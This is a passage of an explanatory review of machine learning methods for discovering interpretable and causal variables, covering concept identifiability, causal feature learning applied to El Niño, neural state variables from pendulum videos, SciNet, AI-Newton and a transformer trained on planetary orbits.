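Gamella and colleagues treat the tunnel's control inputs as the true causal variables. This is reasonable because each can be set separately, but engineers chose those inputs. They could have built a lamp with controls for hue and total brightness, and the same pictures would then have had different correct answers. In simulated benchmarks, the programmer chooses the variables. The images in dSprites, which Locatello and colleagues used, show simple white figures, and their true factors include shape, size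 and position because somebody wrote a program that takes those as inputs. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers far more realistic scenes, but they are also simulated, because scoring a method requires known causal variables.

A high score on such a benchmark shows that a method can recover variables that a person built into the data. This is a fair test of the theorems, but weak evidence that a machine would find variables people recognize in data that no person arranged. A method may also score low despite finding a good set of variables, because the benchmark's author did not think of them.

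### Variables with a few possible values

Zhang and colleagues argue that continuous latent variables are poorly suited to stable interpretation. If a variable is known only up to rescaling, a value of 0.7 has no particular meaning, and neither does a cut-off for calling a patient ill. They study latent variables with a few possible values, such as whether a student has mastered a skill, and prove that these can be identified, up to the order of the variables, from a single data set collected without interventions.

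For example, suppose a test has two questions on fractions, two on decimals and one that needs both skills. A student is in one of four states, which can be relabelled in 24 ways. One relabelling keeps "has mastered fractions" but replaces "has mastered decimals" with "has mastered exactly one of the two". This pair carries the same information, but the second variable is about as odd as grue. Zhang and colleagues exclude such pairs by requiring that no variable affect every question that another variable affects. The odd pair breaks this condition because the decimals questions depend on both of its variables, so the fractions variable affects all five questions. The original pair satisfies it.

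This condition leaves 8 of the 24 relabellings, which swap the skills or exchange "mastered" with "not mastered". The researchers then assume that students who have every skill a question needs do better on it than students who lack one. That rules out the exchanges and leaves two relabellings, which differ only in which skill comes first.

The theorem also requires each skill to affect at least three questions, and the result can fail for exceptional parameter values, which make up a set of measure zero. Some arrows between skills may remain undirected, as usual with observational data. The learning procedure also takes the number of latent variables as an input. Zhang and colleagues report that the variables learned from educational and image data align closely with concepts from the field. But if mastery is a matter of degree, a yes-or-no variable is coarser than the skill it represents,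 because the model's user assumed the skill was binary.

### Starting from the concepts people want

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts somebody has chosen, rather than look for true factors and hope that people recognize them. They model a concept as a direction a in some latent space. The concept has the value b in a picture with latent vector Z if ⟨a, Z⟩ = b. For redness, b would be the intensity of the red. They assume only that concepts correspond to directions in the latent space, which many studies of trained networks have found for particular concepts. They do not assume that Z is the real mechanism behind the data.

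The data consist of a base collection and several filtered ones, such as the pictures in which the object is dark red. The filtering may be noisy. If q describes the noise, the probability of a picture in the filtered collection, relative to the base collection, is proportional to q(b − ⟨a, Z⟩). This ratio depends on the latent variables only through the chosen concept, much as the ratio for the loose window depended only on k. Under mild conditions, n + 2 data sets are enough to recover n basic concepts, up to order, shift and scale. Earlier theorems typically require as many data sets as there are latent variables, and photographs could have far more than n + 2 latent variables.

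The names now come with the data, because whoever filtered the red pictures knows which collection they are in. But Rajendran and colleagues use conditional data rather than interventions, and selecting photographs of red objects does not show what would happen if somebody painted an object red. Their theorem recovers a quantity that people can interpret. It does not guarantee that this quantity is a causal variable, and it recovers nothing about concepts that nobody filtered for.

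### Naming as a game with knobs

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) ask what would let a person apply their own names to a machine's variables. They imagine giving a person a knob for each quantity the person can name, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the knob marked "kitchen temperature" and watches the display. If they can tell which variable corresponds to the knob, they can give that variable the same name. In practice, turning a knob means collecting or constructing inputs that people have labelled.

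People's names for variables transfer reliably to a machine's variables under two conditions. First, each machine variable must depend on only one of the person's variables, so that it doesn't change while that variable is fixed, even if the others change. Second, as the person's variable increases, the machine variable must on average move in one direction. The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues add the second because a disentangled variable could depend only on the kitchen temperature but still scramble its values, placing 18 degrees next to 5 and far from 19.

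The machine that stores the mean and the difference fails the first condition, because turning either room's knob changes both values. A learner that recovers the room temperatures up to order and scale meets both conditions, even if one scale is reversed. So Buchholz and colleagues' guarantee would be enough for naming if the variables that generated the data were the ones people have names for.

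The factors that generate the data are often not variables people recognize. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an apple that looks ripe because of biological processes most people know nothing about. People describe the apple by its redness, which in their account is useful to human observers but does not cause the apple's appearance. A machine that recovered the biological processes would have found the generating factors, but most people would have no names for them. The vocabulary people understand also varies. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would baffle the patient.

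Training the machine on labelled concepts does not fully solve the problem. In one experiment that Marconato and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a network on dSprites images with full labels for shape and size, keeping every figure in the centre. They then moved each figure towards one of two opposite corners and tried to predict which corner it was nearer, using only the learned shape and size variables. The predictions were better than chance, so these variables also carried information about position, an effect researchers call concept leakage.

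## Weather maps in which an algorithm found El Niño

Causal feature learning starts from raw measurements of a cause and an effect, and merges states of the cause that have the same effect. This differs from identifiability theorems, which are about recovering the latent variables that generated the data. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed the method for images that influence a behaviour. Two years later, it identified El Niño in unlabelled maps of wind and sea temperature.

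### What an image predicts and what it does

In Chalupka and colleagues' main example, two hidden coins determine what a small black-and-white image contains. The image has a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar if the second does. Some behaviour T is more likely when the image has a horizontal bar, and also when the first coin landed heads. The vertical bar doesn't influence T and predicts it only because the first coin affects both the bar and T, much as a barometer predicts rain without causing it.

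The table uses invented probabilities. In the last column, somebody has placed the image by hand, so the first coin is heads half the time whatever the image contains. For an image without a horizontal bar, the chance of T is therefore (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25.

| Image contains | Chance of T when the image arises naturally | Chance of T when somebody sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
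| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The *observational partition* groups images that give the same prediction about T, so images i and j belong together if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). The *causal partition* groups images that have the same effect on T when somebody sets them, so i and j belong together if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)). The notation man(I = i) means changing the pixels to image i and leaving everything else alone, including the coins. The table has four observational classes and two causal ones. The causal variable is the image's causal class, which in this example depends only on whether the image has a horizontal bar.

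Merging observational classes in the table gives the causal partition. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this is the normal case. The theorem applies when a finite set of hidden discrete variables generates the image, and T depends on the image and perhaps on some of those variables. T must also come after the image and not appear in it, so that T cannot influence the image. Among all distributions of this form with a given observational partition, all but a set of measure zero have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it, meaning that images in the same observational class have the same effect on T.

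If that is right, an experimenter needs only one experiment per observational class, or four in the example, however many images there are. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes the theorem as a proof that the coarse variables can be learned from observational rather than experimental data. This overstates the theorem, because the experimenter still has to run those few experiments.

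The proof relies on the fact that two images with different effects can give the same prediction of T only if the model's probabilities satisfy an exact equation. Suppose the 0.4 in the table were 0.5. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would then form one observational class, even though T has a probability of 0.3 when the image is set to a vertical bar and 0.7 when it is set to a horizontal bar. Changing either 0.5 slightly would separate them again.

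But the published theorem covers only distributions that share an observational partition, which undermines the argument. If the two 0.5s have to stay equal, changing both to 0.6 gives effects of 0.35 and 0.75, and almost any other shared value also leaves the effects different. The three researchers later acknowledged that a reviewer had found an error in their original theorem.

A weaker claim holds if images come in a limited number of kinds, and images of the same kind arise in the same circumstances and influence T in the same way. An observational class can then mix different effects only if two kinds happen to predict T equally well. In the example, this happens exactly when the two bars are equally good predictors of T, which is plausible. With limited data, near equality would be enough to merge the two kinds, so testing several images from each class would be a sensible precaution.

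Chalupka and colleagues also trained a network to switch the cause of T on or off while changing the image as little as possible. It failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% of the time after 20 rounds of feedback. By then it was adding and removing horizontal bars and ignoring vertical ones. In another experiment, the effect was the digit that online annotators said they saw in altered pictures of handwritten digits, so the causal classes were bound to be human categories.

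### Grain and coordinates

The method determines how finely to divide states, but it cannot choose between recodings of them. In the two-room house, suppose the effect is the reading of the hall thermometer. All pairs of room temperatures with the same mean have the same effect, so the method merges them and keeps only the mean. If the effect also includes the reading of a thermometer in each room, no two pairs have the same effect, so the method merges none of them. People can then label the states by the two room temperatures or by their mean and difference, and the causal partition is the same either way. The method therefore leaves the freedom to redescribe variables that Eberhardt found in linear models.

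Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, rejects "some uniquely true taxonomy" of variables and calls macro-variables task-specific. But once someone has decided which measurements are the cause and which are the effect, there is a single coarsest grouping that keeps all the causal information.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* extends the method to effects that nobody has defined in advance. It groups two states of the effect together if they are equally likely after every manipulation of the cause. The paper tests this on 10,000 images and a simulated population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire a pulse together, and a vertical bar makes the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other neurons don't respond to the images but fire in their own rhythm half the time.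 The algorithm recovered the four image states and four response states, and left out the irrelevant rhythm. Just clustering the recordings would have split each true class in two.

The algorithm found a single cause with four states, whereas a person would probably describe two causes, one for each bar. A further search can separate them, because each bar acts on the neurons independently of the other. In almost all possible systems, though, the main cause contains no such simpler causes. According to the paper, a macro-variable may also be barely coarser than the raw data. So whether the method yields a short list of states that people could name depends on the system.

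### Wind and sea temperature in the Pacific

Winds along the equator normally push warm surface water west across the Pacific. During El Niño, these winds weaken and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. La Niña is the opposite phase. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) reasoned that if El Niño and La Niña are real phenomena and not just conventions, an algorithm should be able to detect them from the relation between wind and temperature.

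They used daily data for 1979–2014 from the strip of ocean within 10 degrees of the equator, roughly from New Guinea to South America. After averaging over a moving window of a week, they had 13,140 pairs of maps. One map in each pair showed the west-to-east wind near the surface and the other the sea-surface temperature, both on a grid of 9 by 55 points. The algorithm had four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict each temperature map from the wind map for the same week.
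2. Cluster the predictions into four groups. Wind maps whose predictions fall in the same group form one wind state.
3. For each temperature map, measure the distance to its near neighbours among the maps that occurred with each wind state. A short distance means that such maps are common with that wind.
4. Cluster the temperature maps by these four distances, which gives four temperature states.

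The second step is a shortcut. Two winds can lead to the same average temperature map but different distributions of maps, and the algorithm would treat them as equivalent. Chalupka and colleagues accepted this risk because whole distributions of maps are very hard to estimate.

The researchers named the states after looking at the average map in each. Two of the temperature states resembled El Niño and La Niña, and they called the other two Warm and Cold after the temperature of the waters off the American coast. The table shows the approximate probability of each temperature state given each wind state.

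| Wind state | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The El Niño state occurred only with unusually westerly winds at the equator, which climate scientists often associate with the causes of El Niño.

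At the time, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defined El Niño and La Niña by the temperature of a region of the central Pacific known as Niño 3.4. El Niño required a three-month average more than 0.5°C above normal, and La Niña required one more than 0.5°C below. Chalupka and colleagues applied these thresholds to weekly averages instead, and counted a departure of more than 1.5°C as strong.

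About 75% of the maps in the El Niño state were above the ordinary threshold, and about 25% were above the strong one. In the La Niña state, the figures were about 85% and 50%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of strong departures as above 50% in both states. Almost no maps in the Warm and Cold states were beyond a strong threshold. These figures measure precision, the share of a state's maps that fit the human definition. They don't measure what share of all El Niño weeks the algorithm put in its El Niño state.

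The sample is also smaller than it looks. Weekly maps from overlapping windows are nearly identical, and El Niño returns every three to seven years, so 36 years contain only about five to twelve episodes.

### How much the match shows

Two comparisons give the best evidence that the algorithm found more than a conspicuous pattern. Ordinary k-means clustering, which groups maps by how similar they look, did not easily reach the same precision, even with up to 16 clusters. Chalupka and colleagues also shuffled the maps in time, which destroyed the link between wind and temperature. All four wind states then predicted nearly the same temperatures, and no temperature state contained a large proportion of El Niño maps. Picking out El Niño in these data therefore required the relation between wind and temperature.

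People had still made many of the choices that led to it. They chose a region that contains Niño 3.4, and the two quantities that climate scientists already use to explain El Niño. They also compared wind and temperature in the same week, a choice that the experts they consulted considered a reasonable starting point. The maps came from a reanalysis, which means that scientists had fitted a climate model to the available measurements to fill the gaps. The number of states mattered too, because with two or three the algorithm could not separate El Niño and La Niña from other weather. With more than four it found them reliably, and as the number grew it divided them into ever smaller subsets. (Some climate scientists also distinguish several types of El Niño.)

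The study is good evidence that an algorithm can draw a boundary close to the human one once people have chosen where to look. It is much weaker evidence that a machine given all the world's weather data would single out El Niño.

It also does not establish that the wind states are causes. The data are observational, and the coarsening theorem does not cover feedback, which is present here because winds and sea temperatures affect each other. Chalupka and colleagues suggest testing the states in a detailed climate model by changing the wind from one state to another and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely. They also claim the theorem guarantees that no wind state mixes different effects, as total cholesterol does. Because of the feedback and the error in the theorem, only experiments like the one they suggest could support that claim.

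The human definition has since changed. NOAA's Climate Prediction Center now compares the El Niño region with the rest of the tropics instead of relying on a 30-year average that lags behind changes in sea temperature (*CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)*, 2026). It kept the half-degree thresholds, but some past events may get a different label. For example, the 2023–24 El Niño peaked at 1.5°C on the new index, compared with 2.1°C on the old one (Climate Prediction Center, 2026). So if the algorithm called a map El Niño and the 2016 definition did not, the algorithm was not necessarily wrong.

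In an article on PreventionWeb, the NOAA scientist Michelle L'Heureux explains that the index was changed because the old one was "increasingly misaligned with changes in the atmosphere" that are part of El Niño. The new one seems to capture the link between ocean and atmosphere better. Forecasters therefore revised their variable to follow much the same relation that the algorithm used. This suggests that the algorithm's variable matched theirs because climate scientists had spent decades refining the idea of El Niño to fit how wind and water interact. Such close agreement seems less likely for everyday concepts that nobody has refined in this way.

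### Working with variables that merge too much

Earlier work on causal abstraction mostly dealt with coarse variables that keep all the relevant information. For instance, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives conditions under which averages of many small variables form a causal model that agrees exactly with the detailed one. But people and data-compression methods often merge states that have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, show how to reason with the resulting variables.

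In their example, two insurance companies sell the same three plans, two cheap and one expensive. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under the good cheap plan and 0.1 under the bad one. The first company offers the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and the second does the reverse. If an analyst records only "cheap" or "expensive", giving a customer a cheap plan is an ambiguous intervention, like setting total cholesterol.

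Xia and Bareinboim treat "set the plan to cheap" as a random draw from the cheap plans, in the proportions the company normally offers. The probability that a claim succeeds is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. The coarse causal graph therefore needs an arrow from the company to the claim's success, although the company affects success only through the plan. Xia and Bareinboim give general rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting graph captures all the constraints on the coarse variables.

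A machine that tracks finer variables could therefore still answer causal questions in people's coarser terms, but its answers would hold only while the mix of detailed states stayed the same. If the first company dropped its bad cheap plan, the success rate for its cheap plans would rise from 0.74 to 0.9 even though the remaining plans hadn't changed, and someone who saw only "cheap" and "expensive" couldn't tell why.

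## Variables found in videos of pendulums, lava lamps and fire

In the El Niño study, people chose the quantities to measure, wind and sea temperature, before the algorithm started. Roboticists at Columbia University tried to automate that choice too. Their paper, *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021), describes a system that receives only video of something moving and returns a short list of variables that predict the motion. For a double pendulum it returned four variables, two of which the researchers could not identify.

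A set of state variables describes the present condition of a system completely and without redundancy. For a single pendulum, physicists normally use the arm's angle and its angular velocity. A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so the Columbia system takes in two consecutive frames at a time.

### From frames to neural state variables

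The system works in three steps:

1. An encoder network compresses a pair of frames into a latent vector, and a decoder network turns that vector into a prediction of the next pair. Training penalizes only the difference in pixels between the predicted and actual frames.
2. An algorithm estimates the *intrinsic dimension* of the latent vectors, which is the smallest number of independent variables that could describe the system's state.
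3. A second encoder and decoder compress each latent vector to that many numbers and reconstruct it. Chen and colleagues call these numbers *neural state variables*.

The latent vector in the first step has 64 numbers in one version and 8,192 in another, far more than are needed to describe a pendulum. The researchers tried shrinking it directly, but the network's predictions failed while the vector was still much larger than the minimum size.

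The second step uses a method by Levina and Bickel, which counts neighbouring points. Each pair of frames gives one point in the latent space. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2^d. For the double pendulum, the growth corresponded to a factor of about 26, or 2^4.7, so the estimate was 4.7 dimensions.

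The table lists all nine systems. The swing stick is a desk ornament with jointed arms, and the air dancer is a small fabric figure that flails above a fan.

| System | Footage | Known dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | Simulated | 2 | 2.19 |
| Reaction–diffusion (a spiral wave) | Simulated | 2 | 2.16 |
| Single pendulum | Simulated | 2 | 2.05 |
| Rigid double pendulum | Filmed | 4 | 4.71 |
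| Swing stick | Filmed | 4 | 4.89 |
| Elastic double pendulum | Simulated | 6 | 5.34 |
| Air dancer | Filmed | Unknown | 8 (rounded) |
| Lava lamp | From YouTube | Unknown | 8 (rounded) |
| Fire | From YouTube | Unknown | 24 (rounded) |

Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This gave the right answer for all six known systems, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would have wrongly given 5 for the last three. The rule makes sense for pendulums, but it comes from mechanics, so the paper's claim to use no prior knowledge of the physics is not quite right. It is also unclear why the variables of a fire should come in pairs.

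The numbers for the three unknown systems are much less certain. In *LyTimeT*, a later paper that shares a senior author with the original, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) list new estimates from the 2022 method of 4.29 for the air dancer, 5.17 for the lava lamp and 10.25 for fire. They nevertheless treat 8, 8 and 24 as correct and credit their own method with reproducing them. The amount of footage is also a problem. The fire video has only about 86,000 frames, but in 24 dimensions, doubling the distance should multiply the number of neighbours by about 17 million. The estimate must therefore rest on a very narrow range of distances.

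Even a reliable estimate of the number of state variables would apply only to the motion in the footage. If a double pendulum's arms always swung gently in step, it would appear to have two variables instead of four, and a network trained on that footage would not need the other two.

### What the four variables were

According to a press release from Columbia Engineering (2022), two of the double pendulum's variables loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with angular and linear velocities, kinetic and potential energies, and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Chen said they did not yet understand the mathematical language the program was using.

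Chen and colleagues sound more optimistic because they asked an easier question, whether the familiar quantities can be calculated from all four neural state variables together. They trained another small network to do this, using labels for 30% of the data. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the angular velocities. For comparison, the two angles changed by about 8 and 18 degrees between the input frames and the frames to be predicted, according to the paper's appendix. Four numbers obtained from the latent vectors by a standard linear method gave errors of at least 17 degrees for the angles.

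So the four variables contained much of the information about angles and velocities, but it was spread across them. This is roughly what the report calls a recoding, although the large errors suggest the compression also lost some detail.

The variables were useful even though nobody could name them. When Chen and colleagues fed the system's predictions back into it to forecast further ahead, the versions with 64 and 8,192 numbers soon produced blurred or empty pictures of the double pendulum. Passing each prediction through the four neural state variables kept the pictures realistic, because few combinations of four numbers describe an impossible state. Forecasts were best when the system used a larger vector for three to six steps and then the four variables for one step.

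### Why a restart gives different variables

Columbia Engineering reports that each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different. The paper also says that the set of state variables is not unique.

The reason is the same freedom that prevents a learner from identifying latent variables in still pictures without further assumptions. With video, the rule that updates the variables has to be recoded too. If the original variables follow v_{t+1} = f(v_t), then the variables w = ξ(v), where ξ is any smooth function with a smooth inverse, follow

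w_{t+1} = ξ(f(ξ⁻¹(w_t))),

and both versions produce exactly the same video. The second network's training can't distinguish them either, since a decoder that first undoes ξ reconstructs every latent vector just as well. Some recodings may be easier for a network to learn than others, but many are about equally easy, and the random starting weights then decide among them. The number of variables stays the same because a smooth invertible recoding can't change the dimension.

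However, a recoding has to keep every state distinct. A pendulum's kinetic and potential energies, which Chen and colleagues suggest as an alternative to its angle and velocity, are a coarser description and cannot replace them. A pendulum rising through a certain height has the same two energies as one falling through it at the same speed, but the two move differently afterward.

Columbia Engineering announced the results under the headline "Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics" and concluded that there are other ways to describe the universe. That is true only in a weak sense, because the sets of variables are not rival theories. Each set that captures the full state implies the same motion as the textbook set.

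It is also unclear whether the neural state variables are causal variables. Chen and colleagues tested the system's robustness only by changing the images, covering parts of the frames with coloured squares and adding noise. To test the variables as causes, somebody would have to push the pendulum itself and check whether the system predicted the result.

### Building in some physics

Posner and colleagues argue that researchers have to encourage explanatory structure during training because they cannot simply extract an explanation from a trained network. Several groups have tried to encourage such structure using the Columbia videos or similar ones.

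Chavelli, Khoo and colleagues, in *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems*, kept the first network and replaced the second. They criticize the original method's even-number rounding as open to confirmation bias, and its variables as entangled or redundant. They added three constraints, one after another:

- Half the variables represent positions, and the other half must be their rates of change.
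- A penalty pushes the variables towards independence and pushes unneeded ones towards zero. The network starts with ten variables, and the researchers count those that remain active.
- The variables must obey Hamilton's equations, which describe mechanical systems that conserve energy. A further network learns the energy function.

With the second constraint, the method found the correct number of variables for all five systems tested, without rounding. But the number of variables it keeps depends on how heavily training penalizes reconstruction errors, and Chavelli and colleagues weighted this penalty differently across systems, from 7 to 50. If nobody knew how many variables a system had, it would be hard to tell which weight was right.

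The variables also became more familiar, though not the textbook ones. For the double pendulum, the two position variables followed the horizontal positions of the arms rather than their angles. The elastic pendulum's variables roughly followed the arms' positions and the length of the spring. For the single pendulum, the position variable was correlated with cos 2θ, where θ is the arm's angle. Since cos 2θ is the same whether the arm is 30 degrees to the left or to the right, a variable that tracked it exactly would give the same value for two positions that people distinguish. These comparisons come from plots of one trajectory per system.

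The constraints limit where the method applies. A pendulum approximately conserves energy, but a flame does not. Chavelli and colleagues did not test the method on the air dancer, the lava lamp or fire.

Yu and colleagues find familiar variables more directly. They fit a simple model that predicts each known quantity from the latent vector, then keep the latent dimensions that correspond best to those quantities. This method works only if someone has already measured the right quantities, so it can't reveal the variables of a fire.

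Other researchers prefer variables that obey simple equations. The simulated single pendulum shows why this can help. If ω is the angular velocity, the usual variables follow two short laws: θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −29.4 sin θ. Recoding them as u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω gives

u′ = (u − v)/2 − 29.4 sin((u + v)/2)

v′ = (u − v)/2 + 29.4 sin((u + v)/2),

where the prime means a rate of change. The predictions are the same but the equations are longer, so a learner that favours short equations would choose θ and ω over u and v.

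*Pixel2Phys* (2026) applies this idea to video, searching for the variables and their law at the same time. The law must be a compact expression built from a library of candidate functions, such as polynomials and trigonometric terms. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) presents a similar system, FLARE, for objects driven by an outside force. FLARE receives the force as a separate input alongside the video, so the equation it learns includes the force's effect. This makes FLARE closer to a causal model than the Columbia system, which only has footage of undisturbed motion.

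### How SciNet arrived at Sun-centred angles

An earlier network, SciNet, shows how well a preference for simple laws can work and what its limits are. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Physical Concepts with Neural Networks*, designed it to imitate a physicist who takes notes on an experiment and later answers questions using only the notes. An encoder compresses the observations into a few numbers, and a decoder must use those numbers to answer a question correctly. The numbers only have to contain the information needed to answer the questions.

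*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, a 2018 preprint, describes a test in which a neural network called SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and had to predict its position at a given time in the first ten. The researchers varied the spring constant and the amount of damping between examples, and gave SciNet three latent numbers. The preprint reports that one came to represent the damping almost linearly, another came to represent the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant because it wasn't needed for the prediction.

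The same preprint proves that SciNet needs at least as many latent numbers as the observations have degrees of freedom relevant to the answers. The proof assumes a smooth decoder. Otherwise, one real number could store everything in its infinitely many digits. The theorem doesn't determine which variables the numbers represent.

In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for each of the following weeks, up to 50. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, with Earth and Mars moving around the Sun in circles at constant speed. The researchers allowed SciNet two latent numbers, which it could update only by adding the same constant to each number every week. Its error was below 0.4% of a full circle.

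The restriction on updates rules out storing the directions as seen from Earth, because Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards against the stars instead of moving by a fixed amount each week. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7, so these two angles, φ_E and φ_M, are suitable variables.

The sum φ_E + φ_M advances 10.6 degrees a week and the difference φ_E − φ_M advances 3.2, so these combinations obey a law as simple as the one for the angles themselves. SciNet stored linear combinations of the two Sun-centred angles, although the preprint's summary of the results says it stored the angles themselves. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the test with an extended version of SciNet and again found linear combinations. SciNet had switched from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred description,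 but that description did not require one variable per planet. The household's two room temperatures are related to the machine's mean and difference in the same way.

### Which design choices made the variables recognizable

A small latent layer can't be the main reason that SciNet's variables were easier to recognize than those of the Columbia system, which also compressed its data to the minimum number. Other choices mattered more:

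- **The input.** SciNet received measured positions and angles, whereas the Columbia system had to extract everything from pixels.
- **The sampling.** In the damped-pendulum data, the spring constant and the damping varied separately, and SciNet's training penalized dependence between latent numbers. If stiffer springs had also had more damping, the two textbook variables would have violated that preference. Iten and colleagues state that SciNet recovered the textbook variables under the assumption of uncorrelated sampling. They add that correlated data would require further criteria. (Independence alone does not guarantee the right variables either, as Locatello and colleagues proved.)
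- **The update rule.** Adding a constant each week ruled out Earth-centred angles. This works because the simulated planets move at constant speed. If they moved along ellipses and changed speed, the Sun-centred angles would not follow the rule exactly.
- **The question.** In another test, a free particle hits a ball that is turning on a rod. SciNet sees both before the collision, and the question tells it how the free particle moves afterwards. To predict the ball's motion, it then needs only one fact about the earlier motion, the total angular momentum. The researchers gave SciNet a single latent number, and it stored the angular momentum. With one number there is nothing to mix it with, so the only freedom left is to change its scale.

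People who knew the physics made each of these choices. Iten and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that researchers have to choose the standard for a good representation and that it is not a property of the system. They also warn that more complicated cases may produce entirely new representations that people would find hard to interpret.

### AI-Newton builds concepts from symbols

Another way to get readable variables is to require a written definition for each one. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for Newtonian mechanics. The program works with 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, all with random measurement errors. The experiments range from a single moving ball to four balls connected by four springs, and include collisions and orbits.

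AI-Newton starts with a few measurable quantities, such as the coordinates of a ball, the length of a spring and the time on a clock. In each trial it selects an experiment and a few concepts, and searches for an expression that stays constant or always equals zero. It may add a constant quantity to its list of concepts and use it in later searches. It defines velocity as the rate of change of a coordinate. To define mass, it hangs a ball from a standard spring and records how far the spring stretches.

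The program can also repair a law that fails in a new experiment. Kinetic energy is conserved when balls collide elastically, but not when a spring is attached to one of them. AI-Newton tries adding simple terms to the law until the total is constant again, and the term that works is the spring's elastic energy. It adds gravitational terms in the same way and arrives at the general law of conservation of energy.

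In runs of up to 1,200 trials, AI-Newton found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The laws included conservation of energy and Newton's second law, apart from a factor of 2 due to a different convention. The order of discovery varied considerably between runs. Some runs could define mass by how far a spring stretches, which corresponds to gravitational mass, and others by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring, which corresponds to inertial mass. The program can detect that the two definitions give the same numbers and keep only one. So different runs of AI-Newton can reach the same variable through different definitions, unlike runs of the Columbia system.

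Fang and colleagues say that AI-Newton uses no prior physical knowledge. It is true that nobody supplies mass, force or energy, but a great deal of human vocabulary is built in:

- The world already consists of separate balls, springs and planes, and each has a label.
- Space has three coordinates, and there is a clock.
- Expressions can use arithmetic, powers and derivatives.
- The language has a special category for properties that belong to an object in every experiment, such as mass.
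- The program looks for conserved quantities and for equations that equal zero, the two forms in which physicists often write laws of mechanics.

People also designed AI-Newton's experiments, including simple ones that measure a single property almost in isolation. Given this starting point, it is not surprising that the program found textbook concepts. However, the familiar concepts that Fang and colleagues discuss are a small part of the 90 or so in a typical run. A person could still trace the definitions of the others back to positions, lengths and times, whereas the two unidentified variables of the double pendulum are defined only by a network's weights. But AI-Newton could not start from the video of that pendulum, because someone would have to supply the positions of the arms.

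## Planetary orbits described by Kepler's variables, Newton's or neither

Unlike the planets in SciNet's data, real planets move along ellipses and speed up as they approach the Sun. Johannes Kepler described the shape of these orbits in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained it by the force of gravity. Several groups have trained networks on orbits to see which description, if either, the networks learn.

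### Two descriptions of one orbit

Kepler's variables are the long and short axes of a planet's ellipse, the direction in which the ellipse points, and the planet's present place on it. Newton's are the planet's position and velocity, together with the force on it,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

If the star's mass is known and all planets travel in the same direction, you can calculate Kepler's variables from Newton's and vice versa, so each set is a recoding of the other. For example, in units where G times the star's mass is 1, half the length of the ellipse is 1/(2/r − v²), where r is the planet's distance from the star and v is its speed. The exception is a circular orbit, which has no long axis, so the variable for the ellipse's direction is undefined.

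They do suggest different ways of predicting, though. The axes and the direction of an ellipse stay constant, so one can fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along it. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. If x_t is the position at step t and Δt is a short time step, then

x_{t+1} ≈ 2x_t − x_{t−1} + (F/m₁)Δt².

The first two terms continue the path in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star.

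A network could also use neither Kepler's variables nor Newton's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes a hypothetical neural network in Kepler's time that fits a planet's longitude and latitude in the sky as curves over time, without deriving them from an orbit in space.

### Accurate positions and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and only the star's gravity acted on each planet. The transformer received the positions of these bodies at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth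 of that of assuming the planets stay where they are.

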